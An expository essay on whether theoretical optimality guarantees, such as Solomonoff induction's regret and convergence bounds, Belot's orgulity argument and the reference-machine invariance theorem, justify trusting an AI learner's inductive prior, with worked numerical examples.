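# Can theoretical optimality guarantees justify trusting an AI agent's inductive priors?

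## What it means to trust a learner's prior

A learner is any procedure, human or mechanical, that turns past observations into predictions. Its prior is the set of weights it gives to competing hypotheses before seeing any data. Since the 1960s, mathematicians and computer scientists have proved that certain learners, starting from very broad priors, predict about as well as any rival in a large class. The best known is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. Some researchers think the theorems justify relying on such a learner, or on an AI agent that resembles it, before testing it. Others accept the theorems but think they justify much less than that.

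The dispute goes back to David Hume, who asked in 1739 what reasoning takes us from what we have observed to what we have not. In a shorter version of 1748, his example was bread, which has nourished us so far and which we expect to nourish us next time. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument as a dilemma. Pure reason cannot justify the prediction, because it can establish only what nobody can coherently deny, and there is no contradiction in supposing that the next loaf will poison us. Experience cannot justify it either, because arguing that such predictions will work again since they have worked before assumes that the future resembles the past, which is what had to be shown. Hume did not advise anyone to stop predicting. He thought we predict out of habit, which a machine lacks until somebody supplies it.

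### Why no learner can do without a prior

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) illustrate Hume's point with a numerical example in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. An unknown function maps each integer from 0 to 18 to an integer in the same range. It is known to map 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The task is to predict its output for 0.

Sixteen inputs are still open, with 19 possible outputs each, so 19<sup>16</sup> functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the data. Fixing the answer for input 0 leaves 15 inputs open, so the same number of these functions, 19<sup>15</sup> (about 15 quintillion), give each answer from 0 to 18.

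Most people would still say 0, because the function *f*(*x*) = *x* fits all three observations. But so does

$$g(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19},$$

where "mod 19" means keeping only the remainder after division by 19. The product vanishes at 4, 8 and 11, and at input 0 the function gives 9. It looks rigged. One might reply that *f* comes from a small family, the 361 straight lines, so that its fit to three points counts for something, whereas a large family can fit almost anything. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that *g* also belongs to a family of 361, the functions that begin *x*³ − 4*x*² and then add a straight line. A learner that searches the first family does well if the truth is *f* and badly if it is *g*. For a learner that searches the second family it is the other way round. Nothing in the three observations breaks the tie.

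A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one extension of the data to another that fits equally well. A prior is one form of inductive bias, written out as numbers.

Could a learner refuse to have one? Suppose it gives all 19<sup>19</sup> functions equal weight and updates by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the new observation and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The three observations delete every function that does not fit and leave the survivors equal. The learner's probability for each answer at input 0 is 1/19, which is what it was before the learner saw anything. Eighteen observations would leave it just as ignorant about the nineteenth. (Nor can it pick up a bias from earlier problems, since the same count applies to a series of problems.)

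Results of this kind, known as no-free-lunch theorems, show that a learner's success depends on a match between its bias and the world, and that the data alone cannot supply that bias. They do not show that learning is impossible, because the count gives all functions equal weight and the world may not. If functions like *f* occur much more often than functions like *g*, a learner biased towards straight lines will keep doing well. Equal weighting is itself a prior, the one under which a learner gains nothing from experience.

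### Hypotheses as programs

Nineteen inputs allow only a few questions, but a general-purpose learner needs a setting that covers nearly any question. The usual choice is sequence prediction, in which the learner sees a string of bits, states a probability for the next bit, sees that bit, and repeats the process. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that this setting loses very little generality, because one can rewrite other inductive problems in the same form. Sorting photographs, for instance, becomes the task of continuing a sequence of alternating photographs and labels.

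A hypothesis here is a rule that gives a probability ν(*x*) to every finite string *x*. Solomonoff admitted every such rule that a computer program can express. This requires fixing a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, which amounts to choosing a programming language. Every hypothesis then has a size, the length in bits of a program for it. Similarly, the Kolmogorov complexity of any object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it on the reference machine. A million ones in a row have low complexity, since a very short program prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that outputs it is much shorter than the record itself.

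Solomonoff's prior gives a hypothesis with a program of ℓ bits the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight. Although there are infinitely many programs, their weights have a finite sum if no program is the beginning of another. Bédard (2025) proves this in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* by matching each program to the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits start with that program's bits. The interval for a program of ℓ bits has length 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, the same as the program's weight. Because no program is the beginning of another, the intervals don't overlap, so the weights add up to at most 1.

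Solomonoff induction is then the weighted average of all the hypotheses:

$$M(x)=\sum_i 2^{-\ell_i}\,\nu_i(x), \qquad M(1\mid x)=\frac{M(x1)}{M(x)}.$$

The formula on the left gives the probability of a whole string *x*. The one on the right gives the probability that the next bit after *x* is 1, where *x*1 is *x* with a 1 added to the end. Equivalently, *M*(*x*) is the probability that the reference machine prints something starting with *x* when it is fed coin tosses in place of a program. No program can compute *M*, because no program can determine in general which other programs will ever produce their output.

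In a toy version with three hypotheses, the program 0 stands for "every bit is 1", the program 10 for "the bits alternate, starting with 1", and the program 11 for "each bit is a fair coin toss". Their lengths are 1, 2 and 2, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Suppose the data are 1, 1, 0.

| Data so far | Weight of "all ones" | Weight of "alternating" | Weight of "coin" | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
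|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 7/8 |
| 1 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 9/14 |
| 1, 1 | 8/9 | 0 | 1/9 | 17/18 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The first 7/8 is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2. After a 1 arrives, the coin's weight becomes 1/4 × 1/2 divided by 7/8, which is 1/7, and the other entries are calculated the same way. For the third bit, the mixture assigns a probability close to 1 to another 1, but the bit is 0.

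The usual measure of a forecast's error is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits. The mixture gave the string 1, 1, 0 the probability 7/8 × 9/14 × 1/18 = 1/32, for a total loss of 5 bits. The coin hypothesis gave it 1/8, for a loss of 3 bits. A learner's regret is its total loss minus that of a chosen competitor on the same data, so the mixture's regret against the coin hypothesis is 2 bits.

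Two bits is also the most this regret can be. The mixture's probability for any string is a sum that includes the coin hypothesis's weight times its probability for that string, so the total is always at least a quarter of the probability the coin hypothesis gives. This property is called dominance. Taking logarithms shows that the regret against any hypothesis of weight *w* is at most log(1/*w*), which is ℓ bits for a program of ℓ bits. This bound holds for data of any length, even if an opponent chooses the data.

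### Three things a theorem might support

Suppose the toy data continue as 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and so on forever. Only the coin hypothesis is still consistent with the data, so the mixture gives every later bit a probability of 1/2. Its regret against the coin stays at 2 bits, and the other two hypotheses have infinite loss. The mixture therefore does very well by the theorem's standard, even though it never learns a pattern that is obvious by the ninth bit.

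A learner can be optimal without being reliable. It is *reliable* for a class of worlds if it gets the right answer in every one of them. It is *optimal* relative to a class of competitors if it does at least about as well as each of them, so it may still do badly if they all do.

A mixture is reliable in the worlds its hypotheses describe, because its forecasts there converge on the true probabilities. To trust it for that reason without testing it, one must already know that the actual world is among them. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains what this requires in the broadest computable case, where the hypotheses are all the probability rules a program can calculate. This class is enormous, but the claim that the actual world falls within it is still an inductive assumption that is hard to evaluate.

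Trust based on optimality requires no assumption about nature, because the class now consists of methods, not worlds. As Sterkenburg notes, it is much more plausible that designers of prediction methods are limited to what they can compute than that nature is. We do need reason to think that some competitor in the class would do well enough at the task, and that the permitted regret is small relative to the amount of data. A regret of 2 bits hardly matters, but if the competitor's program is a million bits long, the guarantee permits a million bits of regret, and the learner could spend most of its useful life within that limit.

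*Vindication* is the philosopher Herbert Feigl's term, in *On the Vindication of Induction*, for the practical justification of an action, such as adopting a rule for making predictions. One vindicates a method by showing that it reaches the goal if any method can, without showing that it will. This is close to optimality, but vindication concerns reaching a goal, whereas a regret bound compares scores. If the goal is a finite total loss, which forces the probabilities given to the actual bits towards 1, then bounded regret vindicates the mixture, because the mixture reaches the goal if any competitor does. However, Sterkenburg reports that the mixture's forecasts need not converge to the right bits whenever some competitor's do. A competitor can improve so slowly that its total loss still grows without limit, and the regret bound then allows the mixture to keep making occasional large errors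 forever.

A vindication justifies trusting a learner's prior only if the goal in the theorem is the goal we actually have, and if failing leaves us no worse off than not trying. The second condition often holds for forecasts but much less often for actions.

### Justified relative to what?

Many Bayesians never expected a theorem to certify a prior. On what Sterkenburg calls the "Bayesian establishment view", rationality requires coherent degrees of belief and updating by Bayes' rule, but leaves the starting weights open. Colin Howson argued for this in *Hume's Problem* (2000) by comparing a prior to the premises of a deductive argument, whose validity doesn't establish that its premises are true. Huttegger's 2017 book starts from the idea that rational learning means fitting new information consistently into one's old beliefs. Sterkenburg cites Huttegger for the same conclusion, that the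 justification of an inductive inference is always conditional. On this view, someone who starts with most of the weight on straight lines is right to answer 0 in the example with 19 inputs, but only relative to those starting weights.

de Canson (2025), in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, argues that the position is unstable. Bayes' rule instructs a learner to keep as much of its prior as the evidence allows. Why should anyone be so loyal to weights that have no standing in the first place? De Canson finds the difficulty inside one of the main arguments for the rule, which Hilary Greaves and David Wallace gave in 2006. They showed that updating this way leads to the most accurate beliefs one can expect, where the prior itself does the expecting. If the prior has no authority, the updated beliefs inherit none. So one cannot justify the rule first and leave the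 prior for later, as Howson had hoped.

This criticism of Howson seems right, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that good weights stay good when they are updated correctly. Sterkenburg, who cites the paper, needs only the point that no prior suits every circumstance, which de Canson does not dispute. The weaker claim is little help to someone deciding whether to rely on a machine, because that person needs to know whether the weights were good to begin with, and correct updating is no evidence of that.

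Advocates of Solomonoff induction think they can fill the gap. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) writes that Solomonoff "completed the Bayesian framework" with a "rigorous, unique, formal, and universal choice" of hypotheses and prior, though the body of the paper says "essentially unique". According to Rathmanner and Hutter, the paper argues that the method essentially solves the problem of induction. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, in their textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, say more cautiously that it "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution". If any of these claims is correct, there is one prior that a learner can adopt without first making assumptions about its particular surroundings, and the establishment view is wrong.

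By 2026 the claim had narrowed to optimality, with reliability given up. Ebtekar and colleagues, including Hutter, concede that nobody can be sure the ideal learner will predict accurately, and they rely instead on the proof that no realistic alternative does substantially better. Sterkenburg doubts that even the optimality claim extends to any learner a computer can run, because every such learner has a restrictive bias. He thinks the sensible approach is to find out what that bias is and which data it suits.

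A reader can check such a guarantee in order, starting with what the theorem bounds and what it compares the learner with. The next questions are how much of the bound depends on the reference machine, whether anything justifies the prior's weights, and whether the learner can be built or only approximated. The reader can then work out how much of the guarantee still holds if its assumptions are false. If the learner will act as well as predict, the reader can also check whether the proof still holds when the learner's mistakes change what it observes. The last questions are what a test would add and what the test itself would assume.

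## Reading what a convergence theorem promises

Most guarantees for mixture predictors start from the dominance property in the toy example, which holds for any countable list of hypotheses. If ξ is the mixture and *w*(ν) is the weight it gives to hypothesis ν before any data, then for every string *x*

$$\xi(x)\;\ge\;w(\nu)\,\nu(x).$$

A learner's total log loss on a string is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole string, so

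$$-\log \xi(x)\;\le\;-\log\nu(x)+\log\frac{1}{w(\nu)}.$$

The mixture's regret against ν is therefore at most log(1/*w*(ν)) on every string, which Sterkenburg proves in the same way. This holds even if ν is false or implausible, but it only limits how far the mixture's loss can exceed ν's, and both losses may be enormous.

### From regret to accuracy

Low regret against ν doesn't ensure accurate predictions unless ν is itself accurate. Solomonoff therefore also assumed that a computable source μ generates the data and that μ is one of the hypotheses in the mixture.

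Since the regret against μ is at most log(1/*w*(μ)) on every string, its average over the strings that μ might produce can't be larger. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between μ and ξ. It splits into one term for each forecast, namely the extra log loss to expect from using ξ's probability for the next bit when μ's probability is the correct one. No term is negative. Pinsker's inequality, which Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, list among the standard relations between such measures, then links log loss to ordinary error. For a single bit, the squared difference between the two probabilities is at most half the divergence, if we use natural logarithms. Adding up over all forecasts gives

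$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\big(\xi(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\tfrac12\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)},$$

where *x*<sub><*t*</sub> stands for the bits before step *t*. Solomonoff published this bound for his own mixture *M* in 1978. (*M* needs a small repair first. Some programs stop printing partway, so *M*'s probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 can only raise the probability of a string, so dominance survives.) Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, calls the resulting convergence Solomonoff's central result.

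If a source's program is 100 bits long, its weight is 2<sup>−100</sup> and the bound is ½ × 100 × ln 2, or about 34.7. On average, the squared errors of infinitely many forecasts add up to no more than that. A forecast that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such forecasts is at most about 3,466. Because the expected total is finite, the errors also shrink to zero with μ-probability 1.

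An unlucky run can have many more errors than the average. The average alone guarantees only that, with 99% probability, at most about 346,600 forecasts are off by 0.1 or more. Hutter cites a sharper result for the sum of squared Hellinger distances, which is never smaller than the sum of squared errors. The probability that this sum exceeds ln(1/*w*(μ)) by *c* or more is at most *e*<sup>−*c*/2</sup>, which lowers the 99% bound to about 7,850 forecasts.

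For a deterministic source, the argument involves no averages. Such a source gives its own sequence probability 1 and so has no log loss, which limits the mixture's total loss to 100 bits. Whenever the mixture gives the actual bit a probability of ½ or less, its loss on that bit is at least one bit, so this can happen at most 100 times.

People usually want forecasts in order to decide something. Hutter considers a learner that chooses, at each step, whichever action has the lowest expected loss by the mixture's probabilities, where each loss lies between 0 and 1. Let *L*<sub>ξ</sub> be its expected total loss, and *L*<sub>μ</sub> the expected total loss of someone who knows the source and chooses in the same way. Then

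$$\sqrt{L_\xi}-\sqrt{L_\mu}\;\le\;\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}}.$$

With the 100-bit source, the right side is about 11.8. If the informed person expects 10,000 wrong guesses, the learner should expect at most about 12,500, or 25% more. If the informed person expects a million, the learner should expect at most 2.4% more. The proof assumes that the learner's choices don't influence the data, as when someone bets on the weather.

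### Merging of opinions

The 1978 bound concerns the next bit. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 covers every event in the future, including events that take forever to settle, such as whether the long-run frequency of 1s will be exactly one half. It requires *absolute continuity*, meaning that any event with positive probability under μ also has positive probability under ξ. The conclusion is that, with μ-probability 1,

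$$\sup_A\,\big|\,\mu(A\mid x_{1:n})-\xi(A\mid x_{1:n})\,\big|\;\to\;0 \quad\text{as } n\to\infty,$$

where *A* ranges over all events and *x*<sub>1:*n*</sub> is the data so far. The largest disagreement between the two about anything at all shrinks to nothing. Sterkenburg derives the reliability of mixture predictors from this theorem, since dominance guarantees absolute continuity.

For a mixture, the ratio ξ(*x*)/μ(*x*) shows why convergence holds as the string grows. If μ generates the data, this ratio behaves like a gambler's fortune in a game that is fair or worse, and such a fortune converges with probability 1. Dominance keeps the limit above zero. Once the ratio has almost stopped changing, ξ and μ must assign almost the same probability to whatever comes next.

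Absolute continuity is a real restriction, and it can fail even for a coin. Suppose a learner spreads its weight evenly over all biases between 0 and 1, and the coin is in fact fair. Its forecasts for the next toss approach ½. But it gives probability 0 to the event that the long-run frequency of heads is exactly ½, because no single bias has any weight of its own. The true source gives that event probability 1, and more tosses never narrow the gap. The learner does achieve what Huttegger and colleagues, following Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, call *weak merging*, which requires agreement only about the next step.

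The theorem also applies if μ is another person's opinion, which is why statisticians speak of merging of opinions. Two people will each be certain that their forecasts will converge, provided their priors agree on which events are possible. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that, for priors a computer can work with, this initial agreement must include substantive assumptions about the world, and that agreeing that the world is computable is not enough.

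### Five questions for any such theorem

A reader of a convergence or regret theorem can ask which environments it covers, which competitor it compares the learner with, how it measures loss, how large its constant is, and by when the promised result must hold. The answers differ even among theorems with nearly the same proof.

| Theorem | Worlds | Competitor | Loss | Constant | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
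| Regret bound | Every sequence | Any hypothesis ν in the mixture | Log loss | log(1/*w*(ν)) | Holds for the total at every length |
| Solomonoff's 1978 bound | Computable sources | The true source | Squared error of the next-bit forecast | ½ ln(1/*w*(μ)) | Holds for the total, with no date for any single error |
| Hutter's decision bound | Sources in the mixture | Someone who knows the source | Any loss from 0 to 1 per step | √(2 ln(1/*w*(μ))), between square roots | Holds for the total at every length |
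| Blackwell–Dubins | Sources absolutely continuous with respect to the learner | The true source | Largest gap over all future events | None | Eventually |

*Worlds.* A prior can look more open than it is. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) describes an example that David Freedman published in 1963. Suppose each independent observation can be any whole number, and the chances of the numbers are fixed but unknown. For any true hypothesis about those chances and any false one, there is a prior that gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of the true one but leads an agent to become more and more certain of the false one. This can't happen with finitely many possible outcomes. Dominance also rules it out, but only by requiring positive weight on the truth itself, which is a stronger demand than positive weight nearby.

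The 1978 bound compares the learner with the true source and shows that the learner catches up, but even the true source may predict poorly. If the data are fair coin tosses, a learner that matches the source perfectly will still guess about half of them wrong. The bound limits only the error that comes from not knowing the source, so a user who needs correct guesses also has to ask how predictable the source is.

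*Loss.* Squared error gives little weight to mistakes about rare events. Suppose the true chance of an accident is 1% and the learner puts it at 0.01%. The squared error is about 0.0001, so a bound of 34.7 on the total allows about 350,000 of these hundredfold mistakes. Measured by divergence, each one adds 0.036 to a total of at most 69.3, so the expected number is at most about 1,900. Both bounds come from the same theorem, one step apart in the proof, but most summaries quote the squared-error bound, which is the weaker one for anyone worried about rare disasters.

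The prior weight of the true source determines the constant in the bound, and that weight depends on the choice of reference machine. In a family with a continuous parameter, no single member has positive weight, and the bound grows with the amount of data. Hutter gives a formula for such cases. For the learner with a uniform prior over coin biases, the expected regret against a fair coin after a million tosses is at most about 6.7 nats, or 9.6 bits. This is far less than 100 bits, but it grows without limit, by about 2.3 nats for every further hundredfold increase in the number of tosses.

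The expected total of 3,466 bad forecasts puts no limit on when they occur. They could come in the first hour or be scattered over a billion years. In the abstract of his 2007 paper, Hutter contrasts "strong total and future bounds" with "weak instantaneous bounds".

A long record of correct predictions does not necessarily reduce the error that a regret bound still allows. Suppose a source prints 1s until some very distant step and 0s from then on, and its program has 100 bits. A rival program of 10 bits prints 1s forever. Both fit the data perfectly until the switch, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their weights where it started, at 2<sup>90</sup> to 1 in favor of the rival. The learner at that moment is a new mixture with the current weights, so the regret bound starts afresh from there and still allows at least 90 of the original 100 bits of loss, even after millions of correct forecasts.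 Success lowers the remaining bound only when rival hypotheses lose weight, and a hypothesis that predicts well until the moment when a mistake would do the most harm would keep its weight relative to the truth until then.

### Probability 1 according to whom?

In both the 1978 theorem and Blackwell and Dubins's, "with probability 1" refers to probability under the source that generates the data. A fair coin could land heads forever, and a mixture that includes "all heads" would then become certain of that hypothesis and be wrong about the coin. The theorems allow such exceptions because together they have probability 0 under the source. Applying either theorem therefore requires assuming that it covers the source and that the data are not one of these exceptions.

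Hutter's 2005 paper examines whether forecasts converge on every individual sequence that counts as random for the source, rather than only "with probability 1". Under a generalised definition of randomness, the answer depends on the class of hypotheses. For coins, convergence holds when the possible biases are dense, but it can fail on a random sequence when there are gaps between them. Averaging over sequences therefore hides exceptions that are not obviously unusual.

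Another well-known result, the convergence-to-the-truth theorem, uses the probability that the learner itself assigns. Let *P* be a Bayesian's prior over infinite sequences and *H* any hypothesis whose truth depends on the sequence. With *P*-probability 1, the Bayesian's probability for *H* goes to 1 if *H* is true and to 0 if it is false. The theorem thus uses the prior to assess the prior's own reliability, and it holds even for a learner that starts out certain that a coin lands heads one time in three. *Deterministic Convergence and Strong Regularity* attributes to Clark Glymour, John Earman and others the complaint that such theorems concern how Bayesians believe their probabilities will behave, when they should establish how those probabilities will in fact behave.

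A mixture is a weighted average of the learner's hypotheses. If each hypothesis gives probability 0 to the learner failing on data from that hypothesis, then the mixture also gives probability 0 to the learner failing. The learner is certain it will succeed because it is certain that one of its hypotheses generates the data. We wanted to check that assumption, so the learner's confidence can't count as evidence for it.

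### Belot's charge of pride

Belot thinks Bayesianism has a more fundamental problem than a lack of outside support. He charges that it requires a kind of arrogance, which he calls "orgulity," an old word for pride.

In one version of his argument, a learner sees an endless binary sequence bit by bit. After each bit, it gives a probability that the sequence is *eventually constant*, meaning that from some point on it is all 0s or all 1s. No finite amount of data can settle this, because any finite string has continuations of both kinds. The learner succeeds on a sequence if its probability eventually stays at or above ½ when the sequence is eventually constant, or below ½ when it is not. The sequences on which it fails form its *failure set*.

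Suppose the learner puts half its prior on a fair coin and divides the other half among a list of the eventually constant sequences, in shares of 9/10, 9/100, 9/1000 and so on. Belot calls such a prior open-minded, because no finite amount of data can fix its verdict permanently. To raise the learner's probability for "eventually constant", an adversary shows it bits from one sequence on the list. Each bit halves the coin's part of the prior and leaves the chosen sequence's part unchanged. To lower the probability again, the adversary repeatedly shows the bit that contradicts the most probable listed sequence that still fits the data. Each such bit cuts the list's part to a tenth or less, while the coin's part only halves. By alternating between these two strategies, the adversary can produce a sequence on which the learner's verdict never settles.

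Belot measures how common these sequences are using topology, which can compare the sizes of sets without presupposing a probability. The idea can be explained with a game in which two players take turns adding a finite block of bits to a growing string. A set of sequences is topologically large, or *residual*, if the player who moves second can always force the result into the set. A set is small, or *meagre*, if its complement is residual. Against an open-minded learner, the second player can answer any block with one that pushes the probability above ½ and then below it. The failure set is therefore residual, even though, by the convergence theorem, the learner gives it probability 0.

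Changing the prior doesn't help much. A learner that believes only in the fair coin fails only on the eventually constant sequences, which form a meagre set. If its prior is expanded to include those sequences in the way just described, it succeeds on them but fails on a residual set instead. Belot proves that, for this problem, every prior fails on infinitely many sequences, and that any finite string can be extended to one of them.

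Belot objects that Bayesianism doesn't let Bayesians admit they might fail. He doesn't blame them for failing, since any other method of answering the question runs into the same trouble. But someone could reasonably choose a prior as the best available for a hard problem and still think there is some chance it will fail. Bayesianism forbids this combination and so rules out what he calls "a reasonable epistemological modesty".

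Belot also gives a version of the result that is closer to everyday forecasting and applies to every prior, so a Bayesian can't avoid it by arguing that rationality rules out open-minded priors. Suppose a forecaster announces the chance of snow each day, and it snows exactly when that chance is below 50%. Every Bayesian forecaster gives probability 0 to a lasting mismatch of this kind, yet the weather sequences that produce one are again typical in the topological sense.

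### How well the replies work

Some replies object to the use of topology, because a residual set can have probability 0. Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, mention the set of sequences in which the frequency of 1s converges to ½. For a fair coin, this set has probability 1 by the law of large numbers, but it is meagre, so its complement is residual and has probability 0. Requiring positive probability for every residual set would therefore rule out ordinary beliefs about coins. In a 2015 response, Simon Huttegger took Belot to be requiring roughly this and questioned whether topology has any bearing on what to believe.

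Nielsen and Stewart think the coin example defeats only a stronger argument than Belot's. He needs only the claim that modesty is sometimes *permissible*, and examples in which confidence is reasonable can't refute that. Their reading fits Belot's wording, since he objects to what Bayesianism forbids. They are sympathetic to the doubt about whether topology matters to belief at all, which does bear on his argument. They think the argument needs an explanation of when and why confidence should follow topological size to be convincing.

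In *Bayesian humility*, Elga (2015) accepts that modesty should be permissible and changes the rules of probability to allow it. The convergence theorem depends on *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their separate probabilities. Some Bayesians reject this rule on other grounds. Bruno de Finetti wanted to allow a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number. The rule forbids this because the tickets' chances must add up to one, while equal positive chances add up to infinity and zero chances add up to zero. A Bayesian who requires additivity only for finite lists can give a positive probability to failing, even on a residual set.

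Nielsen and Stewart extend the reply by proving that, for any ordinary prior, some finitely additive prior agrees with it on the probability of every finite string and gives probability 1 to every residual (topologically large) set. A learner with such a prior is as modest as Belot could ask, since it gives probability 1 to its own failure whenever its failure set is residual.

This shows that modesty and Bayesian updating are compatible. But the modest learner and the confident one give the same probability to every finite string, so they always make the same forecasts of the next bit, and a user who sees only those forecasts can't tell them apart. The learners differ only in what they believe about the infinite future, and the general convergence theorem doesn't hold for the modest one. The regret bound still holds, as does the limit of 34.7 on the expected squared error for any finite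 number of forecasts, because both involve only finite strings.

Huttegger's later paper, *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022), concedes more to Belot. It grants that some hypotheses about infinite sequences may stay beyond the reach of any finite investigation, and argues that standard probability theory can't represent this properly. It instead uses nonstandard mathematics, which admits infinitesimal numbers. In that framework, convergence fails for certain hypotheses with a positive probability that is not infinitesimal. This is more informative than a general reason for doubt, because it ties the doubt to questions that finite data cannot approximate.

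How often the difficulty arises depends on the question. *Pride and Probability* (Zaffora Blando 2024) identifies several classes of problems in which convergence is topologically typical, so Belot's complaint doesn't apply to them. But every sufficiently complex class contains problems in which convergence is atypical.

*Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) shows that, for a learner with a computable prior, the sequences that guarantee convergence are exactly the algorithmically random ones. Roughly, these are the sequences without any pattern that a suitable computable test could use to show the prior was wrong. The paper uses this result against several sceptical arguments. The result does make failure less mysterious, since a sequence that defeats the learner must be atypical in a way that an algorithm can specify. But the learner's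 prior still determines which sequences count as typical. For a learner that believes it is observing fair coin flips, an endless run of 0s is as atypical as a sequence can be, but such a run could still occur.

Belot has shown that a Bayesian's certainty of success doesn't measure how hard a problem is, because the certainty is the same for easy problems and nearly hopeless ones. His argument doesn't show that failure is likely, since topological size is not probability, and it doesn't weaken the regret bound. In the example with the fair coin and the list, the coin has weight ½, so the mixture's total log loss exceeds the coin's by at most one bit, even on a sequence on which the mixture's predictions never settle.

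## Finding how much depends on the reference machine

The constant in Solomonoff's bound is the length of the true source's program, which depends on the language the program is written in. A source that takes 100 bits on one reference machine may take 10 on another and a million on a third. The usual answer is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff indicated in 1964.

### The invariance theorem

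A universal machine can imitate any other machine if its input starts with suitable instructions. Let *U* and *V* be two universal machines, and let *t* be a string that makes *U* behave like *V*. Given *t* followed by any program *p*, *U* prints whatever *V* prints for *p* alone. Programmers would call *t* an interpreter; here it is a *translator*. Now take the shortest program for some object *x* on *V* and put *t* in front of it. The result is a program for *x* on *U*, so

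$$K_U(x)\;\le\;K_V(x)+|t|,$$

where *K* is Kolmogorov complexity and |*t*| is the length of *t*. A translator in the other direction gives the same inequality with *U* and *V* exchanged. The two complexities therefore differ by at most the length of the longer translator, however large the object is.

The argument carries over to the priors. If coin tosses serve as *U*'s input, they begin with *t* with probability 2<sup>−|*t*|</sup>, and *U* then treats the remaining tosses exactly as *V* would. Hence

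$$M_U(x)\;\ge\;2^{-|t|}\,M_V(x)\quad\text{for every string }x.$$

This is dominance again, applied to another prior instead of a single hypothesis. On any data, the learner based on *U* loses at most |*t*| bits more in total than the learner based on *V*.

McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, illustrate the strength of this bound with two coins. A coin that lands heads 51% of the time is about 400 million times as likely as a fair coin to give 1,000 heads in a row, and the ratio grows without limit as the run gets longer. For two universal priors, the ratio stays bounded however long the sequence. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that changing the machine alters the limit on wrong predictions for a deterministic sequence only by a constant.

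### What the constant leaves open

Suppose someone fixes two machines, with a translator of 1,000 bits in each direction, and then collects data. After a billion bits, the two complexities differ by at most a millionth of a bit per symbol. After 500 bits, the translator is longer than the data, so the theorem puts almost no limit on the difference. Sterkenburg stresses that the order of choice matters. The difference per symbol vanishes as the data grow if the machines are fixed first, but once the data are fixed, one can find machines that disagree about the data's complexity by any amount.

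Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, gives an example in which *s* is the result of a million coin tosses. An ordinary machine almost certainly has no short program for *s*, so it gives *s* a probability of around 2<sup>−1,000,000</sup>. A second machine prints *s* if its input is 0, and otherwise drops a leading 1 and runs the rest on the ordinary machine. The second machine is universal, because it can run any of the ordinary machine's programs with one extra bit, yet it gives *s* a probability of more than one half. The example is consistent with the invariance theorem, because the translator that lets the ordinary machine simulate the second must contain *s* and is therefore about a million bits long.

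A bounded ratio between two priors doesn't guarantee that their forecasts agree either. If a computable source generates the data, both learners converge on its probabilities with probability 1, and therefore on each other's. (Computable approximations need not converge, which is part of the dilemma in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*.) But Sterkenburg cites a proof that for any two such priors there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge. The ratio between the two probabilities can keep moving up and down within its bounds forever.

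### The mixing lemma

Müller's machine favors one finite string. A lemma in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how to make a universal prior favor any computable predictor. The lemma is for environments that respond to an agent's actions, but it works the same way for sequences.

Let ξ be a universal prior that gives each hypothesis ν the weight *w*(ν), and let ρ be any one of those hypotheses. Choose a positive fraction *q* and another fraction *q*′ such that the two add up to at most 1. Then

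$$\xi'(x)\;=\;q\,\xi(x)+q'\rho(x)$$

is also a universal prior. The proof only has to check the new weights. Each hypothesis ν now has the weight *q* · *w*(ν), and ρ has an additional *q*′. All the weights are still positive, and their sum is still at most 1. If *q* and *q*′ are rational numbers, a program that approximates the old weights from below can do the same for the new ones. Nothing else is required, so one can give ρ any rational weight short of 1.

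For example, let ρ be "a million ones, then zeros forever", and let ξ be an unremarkable universal prior that expects a long run of ones to continue. Leike and Hutter use the weights 0.999 and 0.001 in a different example, and they serve here too:

$$\xi' = 0.001\,\xi+0.999\,\rho.$$

Write 1<sup>*n*</sup> for a string of *n* ones, with *n* equal to a million. The new prior's probability that the next bit is 0 is

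$$\xi'(0\mid 1^n)=\frac{0.999+0.001\,\xi(1^n0)}{0.999+0.001\,\xi(1^n)}\;\ge\;0.999,$$

because the numerator is at least 0.999 and the denominator is at most 1. After a million ones and nothing else, a universal prior predicts a zero with near certainty.

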